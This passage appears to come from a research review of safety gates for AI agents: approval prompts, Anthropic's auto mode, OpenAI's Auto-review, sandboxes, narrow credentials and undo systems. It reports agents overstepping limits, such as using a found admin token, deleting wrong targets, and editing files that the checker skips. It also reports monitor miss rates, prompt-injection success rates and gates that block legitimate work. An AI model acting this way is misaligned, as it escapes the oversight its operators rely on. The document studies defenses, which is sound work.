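| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
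| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it rose for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. The weaker models may have gained because they make so many wrong changes that they do better when prevented from making any.

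Another experiment supports this explanation. Kang and colleagues removed every kind of entry from the airline table except exact inverses, and the airline has no exact inverses. The gate then blocked nearly every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same experiments. This difference is well within the margin of error, so the results give no good evidence that searching for a reverse plan helped more than blocking almost everything.

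The retail losses probably came from blocking legitimate requests, since customers routinely ask shops for returns. The gate blocked GPT-OSS-120B 150 times when it tried to process a return and 103 times when it tried to process an exchange, because the table lists both as having effects outside the system.

Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. An agent can lose reward whether the gate stops a harmful action or a useful one. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the gate's false-alarm rate and the damage it prevented are unknown.

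### Asking a language model instead

In the same tests, Kang and colleagues tried a critic based on GPT-4o mini, a small older language model. The critic read the conversation and judged each change before it happened. POLAR earned more reward than the critic with all six models on airline tasks. The critic did better with five of the six in retail and five of the six in telecom, perhaps because it could consider that the customer had asked for a return. The comparison is limited because the critic was adapted from another team's method and nobody measured the harm either method caused.

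Newer models can judge tools quite well when they see the source code. Yao and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon decide independently whether each tool was destructive, and the two agreed on 89% of the tools. On a smaller sample, the models' final labels matched those of two people for 51 of the 56 tools the people were sure about. In all five disagreements, the models labeled as destructive a tool that the people considered reversible or harmless, which is the safer mistake. However, the models were judging whether at least one possible call to a tool could do irreversible damage, while an action gate has to determine whether a specific call will.

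A hand-written table gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can see which entry led to it. It is more useful for a small, stable set of tools, such as an airline's booking system, than for a shell, which accepts any command, because most shell commands would match no rule and get R4. A language model can judge an unfamiliar command, but it may judge the same command differently on another day, and its written reason may not be what led to the judgement. A company can combine the two by having a model draft the table. POLAR's design allows this, but a drafted entry has no effect until a person approves it.

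### The same command on a different target

At PocketOS, the same "volumeDelete" call with a different identifier would have deleted a staging volume that nobody needed. A table that rates only the tool gives both calls the same rating. A rule that checks the arguments can distinguish them, but only if someone has listed the staging volumes and keeps the list up to date.

A command's arguments don't always show what it will act on. To judge `rm -rf "$HOME"`, a program must work out what HOME refers to in the shell session where the command will run, and follow any links that lead out of that folder.

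Whether an action is reversible can also depend on what happened just before it. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents, points out that nothing can rebuild a database from the command that deleted it. Every tool in the system therefore has a preparation step. Before a database is deleted, this step saves its structure and all its rows. A gate could check that this copy exists, which is easier than predicting from the command whether recovery will work. The system marks outgoing email and payments as unrecoverable because no preparation would help.

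Checking each call separately can miss damage that several calls cause together. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a €1,500 travel budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is within budget, but together they exceed it, so the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a nonrefundable flight. Trofimov and Novikov also argue that a single scale from reversible to irreversible leaves out properties that matter when something goes wrong. For instance, if a payment request times out, the agent needs to know whether sending it again would pay the bill twice.

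### Why a gate can't stop every irreversible action

A gate that checks only reversibility doesn't account for severity. It would be stricter about deleting an unneeded staging volume that has no copy than about the PocketOS deletion, which Railway could undo.

It would also stop much of the work people want agents to do. An agent takes an irreversible action every time it answers a customer by email, pays an invoice or publishes a web page, and POLAR's veto would block all of these. Waghmare and Sufi let a person explicitly authorise an R4 action, so an agent could send email again, but each message would need approval unless the company set up an exception.

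Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every application asked for approval before using any tool not labelled as safe. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without enforced human approval. The cautious default would reduce that share to 5.4%. But it would also add approval requests for tools that had looked destructive but turned out not to be, raising the share of those pairs that require user approval from 32.5% to 82.6%.

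A gate could require approval less often if it also checked whether the user had requested the action and estimated how much harm a mistake would do. A reply to a customer who wrote in needs much less scrutiny than the same text sent to the company's whole mailing list, although neither message can be recalled.

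## Do checks before each action stop the dangerous ones?

The simplest check an action gate can make is to ask the user whether they want the action. But people approve almost everything, so Anthropic and OpenAI now offer gates in which a second language model decides instead. In Anthropic's tests, its automated gate stopped many more of the dangerous commands than people did. The gate's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, has ranged from about 6% to 81%. It was highest when the forbidden actions closely resembled permitted ones.

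### What people approve

In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole piece of work.

Users who approve 97% of requests may still be reviewing them carefully. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they noticed a danger. An experimenter has to plant dangerous requests to learn whether users catch them.

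Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode, Claude Code's automated gate. The published figures give this breakdown:

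| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. If both had been used together, the testers would have stopped only six commands that auto mode missed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The most likely explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who have already approved many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. But sessions with many requests may also have differed in other ways. For example, testers who clicked quickly from the start may have been more likely to reach 50.

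Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no data to lose. Someone guarding a company's only database would probably read more carefully, though the study can't show how much. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode on these sessions, and a tester who refused every request would have caught every planted command. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to recognise than overeager ones, which often look like part of the job.

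### Why approval wears out

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a gate that sends a person five actions a day for approval with one that sends 500. The second gate may catch more of the dangerous actions, but after 300 harmless requests the reviewer is likely to approve the next one without reading it. A gate can therefore become less safe as it sends more actions for review.

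*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person overseeing an agent is normally its user, who wants the task finished and has to approve each request before the agent can continue.

Many users turn off some or all permission requests. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. For 5% of users the rule covered every shell command, and for another 43% it covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff let every command beginning with "python" run without asking, and that one person's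 settings allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no checks.

Approval requests can also leave out what a careful person would need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

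*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that sometimes the relevant information isn't in the request. For example, a request to delete a storage volume might show only a long identifier. The user would have to look the volume up to learn whether customers depend on it, and few people will do that after reviewing dozens of requests in an afternoon.

### Which requests do people judge well?

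People did much better in an independent study that described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

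The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and still let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. Their decisions depended heavily on the action:

| Unrequested action | People who approved it, of 34 |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
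| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

People were most suspicious of the public post, which they couldn't have taken back once others had read it, and least suspicious of a phone call that would probably do no harm. This suggests people weigh consequences sensibly when they can see them. However, about a third would have let the assistant permanently delete a file nobody had asked it to delete.

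Not every approval was a mistake, because someone who approves the travel insurance may want it, and the approval then authorises it. Yan's study also differs from Anthropic's in several ways, so plain wording may explain only part of the improvement. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, and more than a third of those were for actions the user had not asked for, so participants had less time to tire and more reason to stay alert.

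Yan also tested two ways to reduce the number of requests, and neither protected people better. Participants in one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

In the other group, a language model let eight safe actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested actions. Participants then approved 46% of the unrequested actions. An automated check can thus lose much of its value if it only refers suspicious actions to a person.

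Less is known about professional developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether developers who review an agent's code carefully also pay attention to the actions it proposes. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can save a task that goes wrong slowly, but it comes too late to stop a deletion that finishes in seconds.

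### What regulators expect of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, so an ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside the rule. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

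In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and advises organisations to check that their human oversight works in practice.

That last piece of advice matters most. A company can easily show that a person approved each deletion, but this is poor evidence of effective oversight if that person would also approve most dangerous deletions. The company would learn more by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers.

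*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes forms of oversight beyond approving or rejecting an action, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts, flagging irreversible actions, and letting the person change an action before it runs. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service already offers the last of these. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which gives some support to plan review, but a reviewer could reasonably approve a plan to "remove unused volumes" and the agent could still pick the wrong volume.

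### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a compromise between constant permission requests and no checks. By December it was the default for new terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Auto mode doesn't check every action. In the March design, tools that only read or search ran unchecked, as did narrow types of command that the user had already allowed. Edits to files inside the project folder also skipped the check, because developers can usually review and reverse them with version control. A language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode also suspended very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing every Python command, because they would have let the riskiest actions bypass the check.

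The checker works in two stages. First, the model quickly decides whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides not to block, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions need only the first stage, which reduces computation.

The instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, including irreversible destruction, sending internal data outside, searching for usable credentials and skipping reviews on shared systems. The checker must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. By default, the checker trusts only the current folder and the remote copies already linked to its repository, according to Anthropic's guide to configuring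 auto mode.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision, for example by claiming that a target belongs to it. Removing them also helps with honest mistakes, because an agent that has confused a live volume with a test copy would sincerely describe it as a test copy.

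Anthropic also removes tool call results from the checker's input, mainly because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. The checker did worse on overeager actions when engineers included both explanations and results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

Without the results, the checker can't determine whether the agent found the name "job abc123" in a list or made it up, if the user never mentioned it. It also misses any earlier result showing that customers are using a volume. By August, Anthropic had begun to supply some facts separately. For instance, before a git command that could discard unsaved work, the checker is now told which files have changed.

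When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. This makes false alarms much less disruptive, because the agent can usually find another method without help. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decisions back to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode might also have stopped the PocketOS deletion, though PocketOS was using a different program. The request to delete a volume would have gone to the checker, which could have blocked it just because the user had not asked for any deletion, without knowing whether the volume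 was live. The agent's earlier search for a token might have been harder to stop, because reading a project file skips the check.

### How many dangerous actions get through?

Anthropic published the first results with the March design. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

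| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidental harm, but it comes from only about nine missed actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the checker might miss those more often if they are subtle.

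In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the checker treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. A better warning about irreversibility would not have fixed these mistakes, because the checker had already identified the action as dangerous. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

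The error rates are easier to judge as numbers of actions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and 10 of them are dangerous:

| | 9,990 harmless calls | 10 dangerous calls |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | about 40 | about 8 |
| Let through | about 9,950 | about 2 |

Five out of six blocked calls would be harmless, even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.4%, because harmless calls are much more common. The two dangerous calls that get through matter more than the false alarms. With the same proportion of dangerous calls, about 170 would run for every million calls a company's agents make. Some of those, though not necessarily all, would do irreversible damage.

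The same example shows why Anthropic added the second stage. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless calls to stop roughly one more dangerous call. That might be worthwhile for a system that controls a power grid, but most programmers would probably switch the gate off.

### Evidence from later use

Anthropic later compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an unrequested action at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

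This evidence is closer to ordinary use than the testers' study, but it is a weaker comparison. Nobody assigned the users to a mode at random, so those in each mode may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1 in 100 auto-mode sessions but 1 in 300 manual ones, serious harm would have been slightly more common overall in auto mode (0.024% of sessions against 0.021%). Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

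Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for deception, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and withheld others. Anthropic then improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The checker also improved on the attacks Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2% of those it had previously caught.

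However, the attacks were deliberately malicious, and Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic. Its August announcement has no updated figure for overeager actions like the original 52.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though people in one study caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice is compatible with that result because someone who makes one important decision a day, and checks the target first, is probably more likely to notice a dangerous command than a tester who has just approved 50 routine ones.

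### Why an independent test found that auto mode missed 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues reported a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026). They tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 128 tasks in which the user's general aim was clear but the exact target often wasn't. In one version, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent was allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The tests ran in isolated containers with imitation command-line programs.

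Across the 128 tasks, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe because they affected a forbidden target. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

| Task | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old files from cloud storage | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete old branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
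| Restart faulty services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| Cancel old jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |

The figure is high partly because many actions never reached the checker. When an agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited a project file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode doesn't check such edits, so all 51 unsafe ones went through. This was partly a product of the test, which used files in place of a real cluster and real cloud storage. On a real cloud service, changing a local list of objects wouldn't delete them. But some companies describe their servers in project files, and other programs change the servers to match, so an edit there can do real damage.

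However, the edits explain only a small part of the gap. The checker still missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it examined, or 70%. It also blocked 32% of the safe actions it examined, so it wasn't simply too lenient.

The choice of targets probably matters more. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed allowed and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work. The checker doesn't see tool results, so it often couldn't tell who owned a job with a plausible name. Anthropic had found that most of the misses in its own test were errors about consent, and nearly every decision in Ji and colleagues' test depended on exactly what the user had consented to. They therefore attribute the difference to the kind of work tested and don't consider Anthropic's 17% wrong.

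The test is artificial, but the mistake it measures also happens in practice, as when the agent at OpenAI chose the wrong three virtual machines. If the user has permitted a deletion and the wrong target has a similar name, a checker can easily approve it. Checking the target against a list of what the user owns would be more reliable than judging whether the command looks reasonable.

In this test, the gate raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only slightly, from 29.7% to 32.8%. It helped most with restarting services, where the share rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. Ji and colleagues did not test how people would respond to the same requests, so their result doesn't show that manual approval would have worked better. A user shown only the name job-dev-4812-s might well have approved the request too.

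Anthropic has changed the checker since April, so its miss rate on these tasks could now be lower. But the exemption for file edits remained in October, when *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a newer version of Claude Code. Since then, Anthropic has listed some actions that no mode approves automatically, including recognised commands to delete certain critical folders. A fixed rule like this doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it covers only the commands the program recognises.

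### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It checks fewer actions than auto mode, because Codex sends a request to the reviewer only when it needs to go beyond its sandbox, for example to reach the network or change a file outside it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

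The reviewer also receives more information than auto mode's checker. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for users, says the reviewer gets the results of tool calls and the messages the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It could therefore use an earlier result, which auto mode would have removed, to detect that a volume is live. It can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. However, a mistaken or misleading message from the agent can influence it.

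The reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour, compared with 17% for auto mode, but the two were tested on different cases, and artificial dangers may be easier to spot than real ones. The reviewer also caught 99.3% of the prompt-injection attacks that tried to run hostile code or leak data. This fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included attacks aimed at deleting or altering data, though they consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter.

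A direct comparison by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, is better evidence about the models than about the checks. It covered 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in full-access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off, so the checks had almost no attacks left to stop. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

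Auto-review ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of the exact action refused, and the reviewer checks the retry too. This approval is much narrower than a permanent rule that allows every similar command.

Neither gate guarantees safety against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing, and Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't meant to.

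Auto-review's main weakness against accidents is that it depends on the sandbox boundary. Codex can delete even valuable work without review if the work is in a folder Codex is allowed to write to. OpenAI advises users to keep that boundary narrow. The reviewer can also misjudge the commands it does examine, and in April it approved one that deleted a user's entire project. Most of the home-folder deletions that OpenAI investigated happened in full-access mode, where users had switched the reviewer off.

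## Can systems be built so that one mistake can be undone?

Engineers can often design systems so that mistakes with data can be undone, but they can't undo an injury or a message someone has read. An action gate protects a system only if it classifies the command correctly. Engineers can instead limit what any command can do, so that a wrong decision does little harm no matter who made it. In Christiano's formula, this lowers ρ, the maximum loss from one decision, and therefore lowers the bound on the total loss.

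### Sandboxes

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. As OpenAI described the defaults in February 2026, Codex can't reach the network or edit files outside the project folder. In the cloud, it works in an isolated container, which is in effect a separate computer. On a user's own machine, the operating system enforces these limits, for example through a feature called Seatbelt on a Mac.

The operating system checks each write, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. If HOME points to the wrong folder, `rm -rf "$HOME"` fails on everything outside the project, even if nobody has noticed the mistake. A user who switches to full-access mode removes both limits, so the agent can change any file the user can change and send data to any address the computer can reach.

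Users can have good reasons to loosen a sandbox. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no network access, but users wanted agents that could install missing software packages. Users can now choose which websites the agent may reach in each project. OpenAI warns that this exposes the agent to planted instructions and could let it leak credentials, so it recommends allowing only trusted sites. Users can also approve running a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, and the protection then depends on how well they review the request.

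A sandbox leaves the project itself exposed. It also doesn't protect a cloud account if the agent has a valid token and is allowed to contact the provider, because the deletion happens on the provider's computers.

### Credentials and separate systems

A narrow credential allows only the operations a task needs, such as reading one staging database. A short-lived credential expires after perhaps an hour, so a leaked copy soon becomes useless. Both limits apply even if the agent misunderstands its task, because the service rejects any request outside them.

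An agent whose credential fails may look for a better one. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents a token that had expired or belonged to another environment, and left a more powerful one in a file they didn't need. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent running a DeepSeek model, used the stronger token in all five of its runs that had no written rules. Claude Code and Codex never used it.

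A narrow credential therefore helps only if the agent cannot also reach a broader one, which is hard to ensure. Dhuri's own test program accidentally left keys for four AI companies' services where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four, but no agent used another company's key.

Separating test systems from production limits damage in a similar way, because an agent with access only to a copy can't destroy the original. But the credentials have to be separate too. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it found a token that also worked in production. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Someone also has to keep the test copy up to date, or a trial run may not show what a command would do to live data.

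### Delays, backups and spending limits

A provider can hide deleted data at first and erase it later. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a group of agents that repairs cloud services. When one of these agents tries to delete a file, its tool moves the file to a backup volume instead.

A delay helps only if someone notices the loss in time. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion on Friday evening becomes permanent before anyone returns on Monday. An agent can also bypass the delay if it has permission to empty the backup volume, or if it overwrites a file instead of deleting it.

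A backup also protects against overwriting, provided the agent's credentials can't change or delete it. A company can keep its backups in a separate account that the agent has no token for. But a company that never practises restoring its backups may discover too late that they are incomplete.

A spending limit caps how much an agent can lose through payments. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that companies could approve a budget in advance for compensable actions, so that the agent doesn't have to ask each time. The limit has to apply to total spending. An agent allowed to spend $200 per purchase can still lose $10,000 in 50 purchases, but a daily limit of $500 would stop it after two. Even then, the agent could spend the whole budget on the wrong thing.

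Some companies require a second person to approve large payments or deletions. If two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. But if both see the same uninformative request, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share that gets past both could stay close to 20%.

### Written rules and enforced limits

Writing "never use the admin route" is much easier than building a system that prevents it. Many teams put such instructions in a rules file, a page of text in the project folder that coding agents read before starting work. Dhuri's experiment was meant to compare a rules file with an enforced gate.

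Four agents did ordinary programming tasks with and without a 278-word rules file. Three of them (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) also faced four kinds of boundary:

- A service refused a request, but its documentation described an older route marked "do not use".
- The agent's token didn't work, while a stronger token and a destructive administrator's command were available.
- Something the agent read told it to send its token to another address.
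- A project file recommended an invented software package that the task didn't need.

Dhuri tested each agent on each boundary in five small projects, under three conditions: no file, a rules file that mentioned the boundary, and a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission requests, which in Codex also removed the sandbox, and ran everything in a container with simulated services.

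For the first three boundaries, Dhuri put a gate between the agent and the service. It contained no language model and simply blocked requests on a fixed list. The results for those boundaries were:

| Condition | Gate | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs in which one reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | On | 3 of 45 | 0 |
| Rules file | On | 2 of 45 | 0 |
| Neutral file | Off | 7 of 45 | 7 |

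All five attempts behind the gate came from OpenCode. In one run it sent seven forbidden requests, including one with an administrator's token it had found in a backup file. The gate blocked them all. Without the gate, the service itself refused the requests in three of the seven runs. No gate covered the invented package, and an agent added that package in one of the 45 runs.

Dhuri draws no verdict on whether the rules file changes what agents do at a boundary. Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but a script error caused them to run only with it, so we don't know how often agents would have crossed the boundaries with the rules file alone. Each boundary and condition also had only 15 runs, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance for a verdict. The difference between three attempts and two could easily be due to chance.

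Written rules may make an agent less likely to try using credentials it hasn't been given. Without a rule file, OpenCode got a found token through to the service in all five runs. With a file that included a rule against using such credentials, it never got one through, though it tried once and the gate stopped it.

The rules file also unexpectedly made one agent perform worse. It included an instruction to make certain requests safe to repeat, and Codex applied this to parts of the programs where the tasks didn't call for it. Codex's score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

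The gate's weakness is that someone must list the forbidden requests in advance. A company can easily list the command that deletes its production volume, but it may not know which of its thousands of files exist in only one copy.

### Undoing a chain of steps

When a task has several steps, an agent may fail halfway and leave a mess. The database idea behind compensable actions, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem called a saga in 1987, addresses this. If each step T has an offsetting step C and the fourth step fails, the system runs

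T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁.

It compensates in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of language-model agents. In its travel example, the agents need to book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the first hotel and the outbound flight, paying any cancellation fees, and then plans again. It stores the booking references and cancellation deadlines outside the model's conversation, so it doesn't rely on the model to retain them.

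Chang and Geng's tests used four scheduling problems about a family dinner and a wedding. After a traffic alert at 1:00 pm, DeepSeek R1 planned for a driver to leave for the airport, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM is meant to prevent such errors by keeping a permanent record of completed steps. However, Chang and Geng give examples but no success rates, and rearranging a schedule is much easier than cancelling a real booking.

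Kang and colleagues tried a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation in their customer-service simulations. Average task reward rose in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and business and fell in the other 11. These results give no sign that compensation is an easy improvement, though the simplified version is not a fair test of the full system and reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

STRATUS provides better evidence. Its agents for detecting and diagnosing faults can only read. Another agent attempts repairs as follows:

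1. It records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, rehearsing them first where possible.
3. It measures severity, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity.
4. It keeps the changes if severity is no higher than at the start. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent stops a service and installs a faulty version, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. The undo agent brings severity back to 15. In another example, severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair but ends at 9, so the agent keeps the changes. A rule that stopped the agent at the first sign of trouble would have prevented that repair.

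Chen and colleagues prove that no attempt leaves severity higher than it started, provided undo restores the earlier state exactly and only one agent makes changes at a time. The proof doesn't cover what happens during an attempt, when customers may lose service. Severity also doesn't measure lost data directly, so STRATUS has to reject any action that has no undo. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not detect every destructive action.

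The main test used 13 faults in simulated cloud systems, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model:

| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Further attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Further attempts after undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed repair, probably because each failed attempt made the system harder to fix. The exact rates are uncertain with only 13 faults, but the difference between three repairs and nine is large.

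On a second set of 18 faults, STRATUS repaired half, compared with 9.2% for the agent supplied with that test. This result overstates how well STRATUS repairs real faults, because in eight of the problems the artificial fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected program, while a real configuration error would have remained. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, found that evidence for practices such as agent rollback still comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

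### When undo destroys someone else's work

Restoring the earlier state exactly can be the wrong aim if other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, in which restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later work, also compared two more careful methods:

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
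| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

Merging preserved edits that didn't overlap, but a person would have to resolve any that did. Waghmare and Sufi got the same results with all four versions of the file they tried.

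The same problem occurred in a database when an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo step removed the table along with the colleague's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that checked only for this would have passed despite the lost row.

In git, undo could remove the wrong person's work. An agent committed a change (recorded it in the project's history), and then a colleague committed another. The undo command took back the most recent commit, which was the colleague's, and left the agent's mistake in place, though the colleague's file remained on the disk.

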